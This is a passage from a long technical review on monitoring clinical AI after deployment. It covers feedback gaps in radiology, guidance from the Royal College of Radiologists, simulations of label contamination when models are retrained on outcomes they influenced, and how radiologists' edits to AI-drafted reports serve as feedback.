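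Luo and colleagues report studies in which models trained on about 5% to 50% of the labels matched models trained on all of them. A recent example is *When uncertainty guides learning* (2026), which used entropy to choose which kidney CT images to label. After six rounds, with labels for 2,000 of the 8,716 training images (77% fewer), the model reached 99.7% accuracy, as good as with full labelling. Matching full labelling is a weak test of entropy, though, because 2,000 images picked at random might have done nearly as well on a task where a model can reach 99.7% accuracy. The paper found that entropy's advantage was clearest in the early rounds.

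Random choice is the fairer comparison, and the savings from selecting images can be small against it. In *SmartHisto* (2026), a study of tissue slides, the new selection method needed 53 labelled image tiles to reach a target quality, random choice needed 60, and plain entropy ranking needed 65. *Streamlining the annotation process by radiologists of volumetric medical images* (2025) found that choosing which 3D scans radiologists should correct gave a model no better than random choice did, but this selection reduced the estimated work of correcting missed lesions by 34%.

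Asking experts for fewer labels may not save them time, either. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026), AI assistance did not significantly change how long experts took to annotate photographs of diabetic eye disease, but it helped them confirm significantly more lesions, mostly tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to overlook. A developer who wants better labels may value those extra lesions more than saving time.

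Luo and colleagues know of few or no radiology products that explicitly use active learning. They point out that current payment systems do not pay radiologists for labelling, and that the extra work adds interruptions to a job already full of them. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) notes that active learning depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. A tumour that the model misses with high confidence goes to the bottom of the review list, where no expert will see it.

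### The ten cases that nobody sees

Feedback from routine reading also misses the cases an algorithm overlooks when doctors respond only to what it flags. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the feedback will not identify any of those 50 whom the algorithm fails to flag.

| | Flagged by the AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy | 95 | 855 |

The algorithm's true sensitivity is 80% (40 of 50) and its specificity is 90% (855 of 950). If doctors answer every flag correctly and do nothing about the other cases, the developer receives 135 responses: 40 confirmations and 95 rejections. The ten missed cases are among the 865 patients for whom the developer receives no response. Every diseased patient in the resulting dataset therefore has a flag, and the measured sensitivity is 100%.

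A model retrained on the 135 responses can learn to tell true flags from false ones, but the responses contain no information about the ten diseased patients it missed. The model may even get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose the next version flags only 30 of the diseased patients and 50 of the healthy ones. Doctors now confirm 38% of its flags instead of 30%, and sensitivity calculated from their responses is still 100%. The developer sees an improvement, but true sensitivity has fallen to 60% and the algorithm misses 20 diseased patients instead of ten.

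The simplest fix is an audit in which a specialist reads a random sample of the unflagged cases and the developer scales up the number of misses found. The sample has to be fairly large because misses are rare. An audit of 100 of the 865 cases would find no misses about 29% of the time. With 300 cases, the chance of finding none drops to about 1%, and the most likely result is three or four. Scaling up from 300 cases to 865 multiplies the count by 2.9, so three misses imply about nine in total and a sensitivity of 82%, while four imply about 12 and a sensitivity of 78%. Both estimates are rough, but they are far closer to the true sensitivity than 100% is.

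In independent reading, the doctor judges every case before seeing the AI result. Suppose the doctor finds 90% of the disease, whether or not the algorithm has flagged it. The doctor then identifies 36 of the 40 diseased patients the algorithm flagged and nine of the ten it missed. If an expert settles every disagreement correctly, the developer learns about 49 of the 50 diseased patients and measures a sensitivity of 82% (40 of 49). The remaining patient goes undetected because both the doctor and the algorithm missed the disease, and in practice there would probably be more than one such patient, since doctors and algorithms tend to miss the same cases.

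Some hospitals already work in this order. In *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* (2025), a radiologist read and reported each scan before sending it to the algorithm, then compared the algorithm's results with the report. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, a consultation draft, recommends this order for trainees, with the AI's marks on a layer they can switch on after their first look. The drawback is that the algorithm cannot save time on the first reading.

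A hospital can find the cases that both the doctor and the algorithm missed only by checking later outcomes. It can link all 1,000 patients to a cancer registry, later scans or biopsies, as the researchers in St. Gallen did for mammograms. If eight of the ten missed patients receive a diagnosis during follow-up, measured sensitivity is 83%. By then, the manufacturer may have replaced the version being tested.

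### Why so few errors are reported

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software for chest X-rays. The radiologists called a feedback function a must-have, especially for recurring errors such as nipple shadows or electrode wires marked as disease. The interviewers had asked about feedback functions, so this enthusiasm was partly prompted.

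The interviews also show why such functions go unused. The AI experts wanted to know the type of error, its place in the image and its likely cause, as well as whether the result was right or wrong. But they also knew that radiologists would not accept extra work. One said that "even one extra click is not okay", because a doctor who does the task 100 times has to make 100 extra clicks. One screen probably could not meet both demands for every case. A sensible compromise would be to ask for one click in routine reading and keep the detailed questions for a small sample of cases, with paid time to answer them.

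Many radiologists already find that AI adds to their work. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 22 of 65 respondents agreed that the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. These radiologists are unlikely to welcome having to document each false alarm as well. In Moscow, where feedback took a single click, volunteers responded to at most 1.4% of the mammograms.

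As a result, the public record is sparse. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reported on a discussion at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, where the radiologist Hugh Harvey said that users see discrepancies in perhaps "up to 5% to 10%" of their reports. Many are harmless, but Harvey wants all of them reported and collected. Because so few are published, he said, anyone looking at the available data would think that AI in radiology was incredibly safe. His percentage is an estimate from experience, and nobody can check it without the missing discrepancy reports. Even at 5%, a hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year with AI would have 1,000 discrepancies to record.

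Harvey blames the reporting channels more than the doctors. He wants manufacturers to accept reports from inside the reading software, because a busy radiologist will not search a manual for an email address to report one case. Peter Mildenberger, another radiologist, is piloting a reject button of this kind. Sergey Morozov, who described the pilot at the congress, added that somebody must check what users reject. Some in the audience worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them.

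Hospitals often have no routine of their own for finding AI errors. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Participants who did check commonly compared AI results with radiology reports by hand.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

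In March 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for the specialty, published guidance for hospitals in this position, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. Under this guidance, a department first lists every AI product it has, including the version in use. British law has required such an inventory since October 2024 for software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The department then decides what to monitor: whether staff use the product as intended, whether it processes all the images it should, and whether its findings are accurate.

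The College recommends regularly auditing the AI's accuracy against pathology or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise against reports or follow-up scans. It says departments should track how often doctors and the AI disagree, and compare results between scanners. They should also report any event that harmed a patient, or nearly did, to the UK's medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the manufacturer is involved. The College's questions for suppliers include how users can easily report an error and whether the company collects incident reports from all its customers.

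The choice of cases determines what an audit can measure, as an example for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, shows. In the simple version, a radiologist reviews every X-ray that the AI flagged. This gives the share of flags that are correct but not the sensitivity, for the same reason as in the example of 1,000 patients. In the in-depth version, software searches all the reports for pneumothorax and matches them with the AI results, and an expert reviews the disagreements. This finds cases that the radiologist reported but the AI missed, though a pneumothorax that both missed still counts as a correct negative.

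The College suggests running the audit first in shadow mode, with the AI results hidden from doctors, and again once doctors can see them. Reports from the first phase are independent of the algorithm, and the department can use them to calculate what share of all confirmed cases the AI would have added to those the radiologists found. For the doctor in the independent-reading example, that share would be four of 49, or about 8%.

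The guidance gives the example of a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. That rise could easily be chance if each audit covered 100 cases, with three disagreements in the first and eight in the second, but it would almost certainly be real if each covered 500.

### An unreliable algorithm or an outlying reader

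A rise in disagreement does not show whether the algorithm or the readers have changed. Harvey's rule of thumb is that if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is probably at fault, but if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist.

The first half of the rule works well when something changes suddenly for everyone. The College describes a breast screening site where the AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all examinations, after a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines. The radiologists had not changed, but the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. A new threshold brought the rate back to normal. A department can spot such faults by sorting disagreements by date, scanner and software version.

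Rejection counts alone cannot explain why one radiologist disagrees with the others. If five radiologists each see 200 flags, and four reject about 20 while the fifth rejects 50, the fifth may be careless or overconfident. But they may also work at a clinic with a different scanner, or be the only one who checks the flags properly while the others click "agree".

A blind review can show whether the fifth radiologist is rejecting good flags or the other four are accepting bad ones. The department mixes the fifth radiologist's 50 rejected flags with a sample of flags that the others accepted, and gives them to experts who don't know how any of the radiologists responded. If the experts would have accepted most of the 50, the fifth radiologist needs feedback, and the developer should not train on those responses. If they uphold 45 of the 50 rejections and also find many false alarms among the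 flags that the others accepted, the algorithm is unreliable, and the other four radiologists have been hiding the problem by accepting its false alarms. Where biopsies or later scans exist, the department should rely on them instead of the experts' judgment, since experts can all make the same mistake.

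## Intensive-care simulations: retraining on labels the algorithm has influenced

If four out of five radiologists accept an algorithm's false alarms and the developer retrains on their answers, the next version learns to treat those false alarms as correct. Most estimates of the harm from this label contamination come from simulations with intensive-care records. The algorithm in these simulations predicts death rather than detecting disease in an image. Hospitals record whether each patient died, so researchers can start with clean labels and corrupt them in a controlled way.

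### How a false alarm becomes a recorded death

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients died. The models predicted death from 47 features, such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results.

The researchers considered a case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and switches from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital records the death, and the next version of the model trains on it as if the prediction had been correct. The record is accurate, but it doesn't show that the patient would have survived without the model. If the model instead wrongly predicts survival, the patient in this setting gets treatment and dies anyway, so the label is still correct.

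The simulation repeats these steps:

1. The model predicts an outcome *ŷ* for each patient in a new batch, where 1 is death and 0 is survival. The true outcome is *y*.
2. Where the model has raised a false alarm (*ŷ* = 1 but *y* = 0), the simulation changes the label to 1 with probability γ. This is the doctor's trust in the model: at γ = 1 the doctor always follows it, and at γ = 0.5 half the time.
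3. All other labels stay as they are.
4. The researchers update the model on the altered batch, with or without older data.
5. They reset the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to a chosen value *r*, measured on the original training data and the altered labels together.
6. They test the new version on patients whose labels are clean.

### One round with 1,000 patients

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die whatever the model predicts, and the model flags 80 of those 100. With a false positive rate of 0.2, it also flags 180 of the 900 who would survive.

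| | No trust (γ = 0) | Half trust (γ = 0.5) | Full trust (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms recorded as deaths | 0 | 90 | 180 |
| Recorded deaths | 100 | 190 | 280 |
| Recorded survivors | 900 | 810 | 720 |
| Sensitivity measured on these labels | 80% | 89% | 93% |
| False positive rate measured on these labels | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| True false positive rate after the threshold reset | 20% | 28% | 36% |

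With full trust, the model appears to make no false alarms, because each one is now recorded as a death. The developer still wants a false positive rate of 0.2, so the threshold has to fall until the model flags 144 of the 720 recorded survivors. Among the next 900 patients who would survive, it will flag the 180 it would have flagged before and another 144, for a total of 324, or 36%.

The table's last row assumes that the developer resets the threshold on the new batch alone and that the model still ranks patients in the same order. On those assumptions, each reset follows a simple rule:

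next false positive rate = *r* + γ(1 − *r*) × current false positive rate

With full trust and *r* = 0.2, the rate rises from 20% to 36%, 49% and 59%, and keeps climbing towards 100%. With half trust (γ = 0.5) it levels off at 33%, and with γ = 0.9 at 71%. In this simplified version, scepticism therefore both slows the rise and limits how far it goes. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, partial trust also slowed the rise, and the doctors' own false-alarm rate made little difference.

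The AUC can fail to reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. The wrong labels belong to patients the model already scored highly, so retraining raises those patients' scores without changing the order much. When the researchers repeatedly updated a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, its false positive rate kept rising while its AUC stayed stable.

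More flexible models can also get worse at ranking patients. The researchers tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on patients in order of admission year. With clean labels, yearly updates gave a much better AUC than a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. With labels contaminated by the model's own errors, the updated model did worse than the old one, even though drift had made the old one less accurate.

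### Old data, sceptical doctors and simpler models

Data from before the model's release protects the next version because the model didn't influence its labels. Suppose the developer in the example adds 1,000 earlier patients with clean labels before resetting the threshold. With full trust, the false positive rate then rises to 28% instead of 36%. Half trust without the earlier data also gives a rate of 28%.

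In the simulations too, the false positive rate rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model using only the latest batch. Using all the data, including the original training set, was among the best methods. Refitting the model on the past year alone was among the worst when labels were contaminated, though earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended it for handling drift because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008.

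Doctors might also become more sceptical as a model gets worse. The researchers simulated this by setting trust to one minus the model's latest false positive rate, measured on the clean training set. This scepticism slowed the damage for XGBoost, another model built from decision trees, but not for the random forest. The random forest's threshold had risen on the newer data, so it raised fewer false alarms on the patients in the clean training set, and the simulated doctors trusted it more.

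In a follow-up study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined choices the developer can make, including where to set the threshold. They mostly assumed that every false alarm becomes a label. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, gave a false positive rate of 0.19 on the intensive-care data. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 0.09, started with a lower F1 score but produced better models after a few years of updates.

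The follow-up also contains an argument for specialist confirmation. The researchers compared a model with a false positive rate of 0.2, where a simulated reviewer caught half of the errors, with a model at 0.1 whose errors all became labels. Both began with about the same number of wrong labels, but the first deteriorated much less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline false alarms, whereas the reviewer also caught some that the model was confident about. However, the reviewer caught errors at random, while real doctors may be more likely to accept the most convincing errors. Reader experiments measure how often doctors follow wrong advice.

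Flexible models were more vulnerable. At a false positive rate of 0.2, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although it performed better when the labels were clean. At 0.1 the difference was unclear. Standard methods for stopping a network from memorising its training data reduced the damage substantially. Updating the model more often made little difference if the developer kept the old data, but did more harm if each update discarded the oldest cases.

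### Detecting contamination and discarding labels

The developer can look for contamination by comparing the model's measured sensitivity before and after release. In the worked example, sensitivity would rise from 80% to 93%. The 2020 study proposes a t-test to check whether such a difference is larger than chance would explain.

The test gave a more timely warning when the model had more training data. When an XGBoost model was trained on only 100 patients, the test detected a problem after 40 new patients, but the false positive rate had already risen from 5% to 25%. With 1,000 training patients, detection took 440 new patients, but the rate had barely changed by then. A significant result does not prove contamination, because sensitivity would also rise if the hospital began admitting patients whose deaths were easier to predict.

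Adam and colleagues then tried three ways of discarding suspect labels. Dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best, and came closest to an ideal method that removed only the wrong labels. In the worked example with full trust, dropping flagged patients would discard 260 people, including 80 of the 100 true deaths. It would leave 740 with correct labels, made up of 720 survivors and the 20 deaths the model had missed. The model has most to learn from those 20 deaths, which may be why dropping flagged patients improved the AUC even when there was no contamination. That improvement also means that removing wrong labels does not explain all of the method's success.

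The second method estimates how many deaths there are beyond the expected number and drops that many at random. In the example, the developer expects 100 deaths, sees 280 and drops 180 of them. About 64 of the remaining 100 would still be wrongly labelled, yet this method did almost as well as the first in the simulation. The third drops the flagged patients with the lowest scores, assuming that wrong flags are mostly borderline. It did worse than dropping at random. The main comparison of the three used the AUC, which the same study calls misleading when labels are contaminated, but dropping all flagged patients also did well on other measures.

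The 2022 study tested more elaborate methods, including some that estimate whether each case helps or harms the model. These worked better on random labelling errors than on errors the model had caused. On a small set of credit records, they detected model-caused errors no better than chance. Such errors are harder to find because they resemble typical positive cases in the data used to train the next version, whereas random errors contradict similar cases. Dropping all flagged patients again worked best on the intensive-care data.

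### When the prediction prevents the outcome

A correct prediction can also make a label misleading. If a model predicts that a patient will die and this prompts doctors to save the patient, the hospital records that a patient with all the signs of dying survived. *Error Amplification* excludes this case because it needs different remedies. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both cases under the term outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome but not the patient data it was based on.

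Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated successful treatment with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They tested three scenarios:

- **Retraining a model.** A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, with the threshold set for 90% sensitivity.
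- **Building a second model.** Doctors first used a model for acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. A new model for predicting death, trained on the resulting records, had 8% to 15% less specificity than it would otherwise have had.
- **Using two models at once.** When doctors acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other prediction became out of date. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

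These are relative losses. In an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, a loss of 39%. Among 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from 504 to 657.

A second worked example shows why saving patients can lead to more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them. Doctors save half of those 90, so the hospital records 55 deaths, 45 flagged and ten missed. Measured sensitivity is now 82%. To get back to 90%, the developer has to lower the threshold until the model flags about five of the ten patients it had missed, and it will also flag many more survivors. The threshold fell in the first worked example too, but there the model looked better than it was, while here it looks worse because the patients doctors saved aren't recorded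 as deaths.

However, the 39% loss occurred when treatment prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted. In the example, that would be four or five patients, too few to move the threshold much. Part of the loss may come from another assumption in the standard simulations, that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had cleared and that these patients died. At a specificity of 0.44, this would add about four deaths among patients with low scores, and the threshold would have to fall a long way to catch them. The researchers write that retraining damaged the model even without neglect, but their main results include neglect.

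They also criticise the 2020 study for assuming that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. The criticism is fair for the simulations with full trust, which Adam and colleagues themselves call a worst case, but less fair for those with trust as low as 50%.

Real hospital data show traces of the same effect. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of dangerous bleeding, did no better than chance, while age did far better. Doctors can treat bleeding but cannot change a patient's age, so an algorithm trained on such records may learn to find patients whom nobody can help and overlook those who need treatment quickly.

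A hospital cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model is helping. In simulations reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), the AUC of an unchanged model fell as treatment prevented more of the outcomes it predicted. A hospital might then abandon a good model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a harmful model whose AUC rises. A cancer centre stops giving palliative radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because the model predicts that they will die soon. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients lose the most from the new policy, and their earlier deaths raise the model's AUC.

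### Evidence from a hospital in Toronto

Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. According to *From compute to care*, it runs every hour and sends high-risk alerts to the phones of doctors and the nurse in charge. Before deciding whether to retrain the model, the hospital's researchers wanted to know how much it had influenced its own labels.

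Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patient records for the poster *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025). The lead researcher of the *Hidden Risks* and *Error Amplification* studies also worked on this one. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. The team then simulated retraining at several rates of prevented deterioration, and judged a rate of 10% closest to what it had seen on the wards. It estimated that contamination would change the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the changes would add up. If each retraining lowered the AUC by the full 2%, five retrainings would take it from 0.80 to 0.70 if the 2% means percentage points, or to about 0.72 if it is relative.

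This effect is much smaller than the one Vaid and colleagues found. In their simulation, the AUC fell by 9.5% after one retraining when treatment prevented only 5% of predicted deaths. The poster is too short to explain the difference, and no full paper seems to have followed. The alerts and the doctors' reactions were real, but the retraining was simulated, so the poster is only partly evidence from use. A small change in AUC also does not rule out many more false alarms. In the second New York scenario, the AUC fell by at most 4%, while specificity fell by up to 15%.

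The CHARTwatch team estimated how often an alert prevented deterioration. The poster does not estimate how often doctors accepted a wrong alert and turned it into a wrong label, which was the risk in the 2020 study. The 34 disagreements suggest that these doctors were far from fully trusting the alerts, though some of the alerts they rejected may have been right.

A model can influence its input data as well as its labels. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a model whose risk scores fell when laboratory results were out of date. It had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. After a BEACON alarm, the frequency of testing rose from 60% to 74%. An alarm can therefore lead to new tests, which the model may treat as another sign of danger.

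### Protecting labels instead of discarding them

The most direct protection is to treat a group of patients without guidance from the risk score and train the next version on their data, as Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues propose in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022). A group that is too small produces a poor model, while a large one denies many patients the benefit of the score. The researchers calculate the best size and demonstrate the method on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

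Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a model is hard to justify once it is part of normal care. They prefer to estimate statistically how many outcomes the model's alerts prevented and correct its measured sensitivity and specificity accordingly. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. But the method requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, and no analysis of hospital records can fully rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated patients.

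Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record which predictions doctors act on. Without these records, a developer who wants to exclude cases the model influenced may have to discard every patient with a positive prediction. In their simulations, neither excluding treated patients nor giving the model data on who had been treated fully restored its performance. The 2020 result for dropping flagged patients was more encouraging, but it involved a different kind of contamination.

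*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes automating the record-keeping with software that would tag each record an AI system had influenced and pause retraining when too many of the new records carried the tag. The paper lists no known use of this in practice. It warns that the limit on tagged records is hard to set and that doctors may see the tags as surveillance.

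A hospital could also ask for the doctor's opinion before showing the prediction, and again afterwards. Asking only afterwards is unreliable because the prediction may already have changed the doctor's mind. *Error Amplification* suggests asking twice for a random sample of patients, since doing so for everyone would disrupt the work.

### From predicting death to diagnosing disease

In the intensive-care simulations, a prediction can change what happens to the patient, and nobody can find out afterwards which patients would have survived with treatment. When a radiologist accepts a false cancer alarm, by contrast, only the label is wrong, and a biopsy, a later scan or a cancer registry can still correct it.

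Vaid and colleagues call diagnostic models immune to the mechanism they describe, because treatment cannot change a diagnosis that was already true when the doctor took the scan. The models are no longer immune if the developer uses a later outcome as the label. If an algorithm flags a precancerous growth and a surgeon removes it, a label based on cancer in the next five years will count the flag as a false alarm.

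Accepted errors are the greater danger in diagnosis, and they can be false alarms or misses. In intensive care, only false alarms could change a label, but in imaging, a doctor who accepts a miss files a normal report, and the case gets a false negative label. *Error Amplification* notes that its results apply in reverse when misses are the errors that change labels.

Suppose that 100 patients have a disease and the algorithm misses 20 of them. If radiologists also overlook half of those 20, their reports contain 90 diseased patients, and the algorithm's sensitivity measured against the reports is 89% instead of 80%. A developer who aims for 80% can then raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. The new version reaches that target by flagging 72 of the 90 reported cases, but its true sensitivity is only 72%. If radiologists overlook all 20, the same adjustment lowers true sensitivity to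 64%.

Biopsies can correct the labels of false alarms but rarely those of missed cancers. In St. Gallen, a developer who used the radiologists' recall decisions as labels would have trained the algorithm on 591 false alarms. Using the results of the further tests instead would have avoided all of them. With either method, a cancer that both the algorithm and the radiologists missed would have stayed labelled "healthy" until a later diagnosis. Contamination in cancer screening is therefore more likely to make an algorithm overlook disease than raise too many alarms, the opposite of what happened in the intensive-care simulations.

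Many findings on scans never lead to a biopsy. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) notes that evaluations of imaging AI in use often take the radiology report as the reference standard. If the radiologist saw the AI result before writing the report, both kinds of accepted error can enter the labels. The larger networks also deteriorated fastest in the simulations, which is a reason for caution because image-reading algorithms are usually large neural networks. Nobody has shown that the effect is similar in size for images. Both groups simulated only tables of patient data, and the false positive rate of 0.2 in the main examples is higher than that of many imaging products.

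An imaging department can protect its labels from the AI's influence with less risk to patients than an intensive-care unit can. It can hide the AI result for a random sample of scans, because a radiologist still reads those scans in full. It can also show the result only after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, used the second method in an experiment on knee X-rays. Their experiment also shows how shared errors can distort a test. Fifty-one high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 images from a public collection, with and without an algorithm trained on that collection's labels. When the students' answers were scored against those labels, the algorithm raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Three doctors then regraded the images without seeing the original labels or the algorithm's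 answers. They found arthritis in five of the 25 knees that the collection listed as healthy, and called 23 of the 50 images unclear. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the algorithm, a gain that could be due to chance.

The doctors often disagreed before they settled on a grade, so their labels may not be much better than the originals. Students are also a poor guide to how radiologists behave. But each student entered a diagnosis on screen before the algorithm's answer appeared, and a hospital could use the same method to collect labels from its radiologists that the algorithm hasn't influenced.

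## AI-drafted reports: physicians' edits as feedback and safeguard

The students in the knee X-ray experiment entered a diagnosis before they saw the algorithm's answer, but a radiologist who edits an AI-drafted report usually sees the algorithm's answer first, as finished prose. The radiologist's edits are the last check before the report reaches the patient's doctor, and they give the developer a record of what the radiologist thought was wrong.

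### How a model writes a draft

Vision-language models write the drafts. An image encoder converts an X-ray into numbers, and a language model converts those numbers into text. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, which drafts reports for all plain X-rays in Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system. It receives the new X-ray and an earlier one side by side, the time between them, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. The name is presumably there so that the draft suits that radiologist's style.

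The model then writes the report one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next word is, given the images, the other information and the words so far. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

*P*(report | images, context) = *P*(word 1 | images, context) × *P*(word 2 | word 1, images, context) × …

Developers train the model to make the reports that radiologists wrote as probable as possible. Most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax, and their reports often say so. A model that cannot detect the edge of the lung will therefore tend to write "no pneumothorax".

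At Northwestern, the AI took a median of three seconds to draft a report. The radiologist opens the draft in the normal reporting software, corrects it and signs it. A database stores the draft, the final report and the time spent.

### Cognita CXR and First Read

In March 2026 the FDA gave its breakthrough device designation to Cognita CXR, reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive it (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). The radiology software company Aidoc received the designation for First Read in June. Both products draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to edit and approve.

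Breakthrough designation is for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of serious conditions. Palmer (2026) explains in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that it brings regular contact with the FDA, more flexible trial design where appropriate, and priority review. It does not establish that a product is accurate or safe, and the FDA does not usually explain why a device qualified. Neither company can sell its drafting tool until the FDA authorises it, although radiologists already use both tools in research studies approved by ethics boards.

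A designation can also be much narrower than the product. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that First Read's designation covers four life-threatening findings, while Aidoc intends the software to draft text for more than 100. According to a rival company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), 16% of designated devices have ever received marketing authorisation.

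Cognita's parent company reported in March that the software made X-ray reading 18% more efficient. By December, the company's chief medical AI officer, Nina Kottler, put the gain from drafted reports at about 31% for X-rays and 20% for CT, based on eight million reports. She gave these figures in an interview with Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. Neither article explains how the company made the comparison.

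### Time saved and errors left in

The published studies found smaller savings. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray reports written with a draft to the same number that the same radiologists had written before they began using drafts. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Reviewers rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. But the study was not randomised, and the radiologists chose when to open a draft. With only 400 reports in each group, the review would also probably have missed a rise in serious errors from 5% to 8%.

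The Northwestern drafts contained serious omissions. The team also used the drafts to flag unexpected pneumothoraces, but did not show doctors the alerts. The system missed nine of the 33 that were urgent enough for the radiologist to contact the patient's clinical team. Radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain, while the drafts reported no significant pneumothorax.

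*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised comparison in which 20 junior radiologists in China worked with or without AI drafts. Each of 296 patients had a report from one radiologist in each group, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before release. Drafts cut the average reporting time from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds, or 18.3%, and raised the quality score from 4.12 to 4.36 out of 5.

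The drafts also changed the diagnoses. Radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those without, a difference of about 48 people. Some turned a "possible" finding into a definite one. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior doctors more confidence, but the study had no CT scans or other independent evidence to show whether the extra diagnoses were correct.

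Much of the time saved by AI drafts may come from having a good template. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers who started from an AI-filled form finished 63 seconds faster than those who wrote free text, but an empty form alone saved 51 seconds. The AI on its own also agreed with the reference standard better than the readers did in any format, even when they started from its answers, so on balance their edits made the reports less accurate. Some of the readers were novices, but a developer who treated every edit as a correction would have trained the model on the readers' mistakes.

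Time savings also depend on how many suggestions the radiologist accepts. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists each reported 50 X-rays twice, once with suggested text and once without. Writing time fell by 7.8% on average with the suggestions, which could be due to chance, but by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted many of them. The radiologists who save the most time may therefore give the developer the fewest corrections.

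Unedited AI drafts are now close in quality to radiologists' own reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI's reports and 3.0% of the radiologists'. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a larger study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI drafts and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Missed findings were about equally common in both (18.5% and 17.8%). Drafts this good save time, but their remaining errors are harder to spot because a radiologist must read many acceptable reports to find one that is dangerously wrong.

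### What an edit can teach the model

A developer can pair the X-ray with the edited report and train the model to write that report. Alternatively, the developer can use preference training, which means marking the edited report as better than the draft and adjusting the model to make the edited report more probable relative to the draft.

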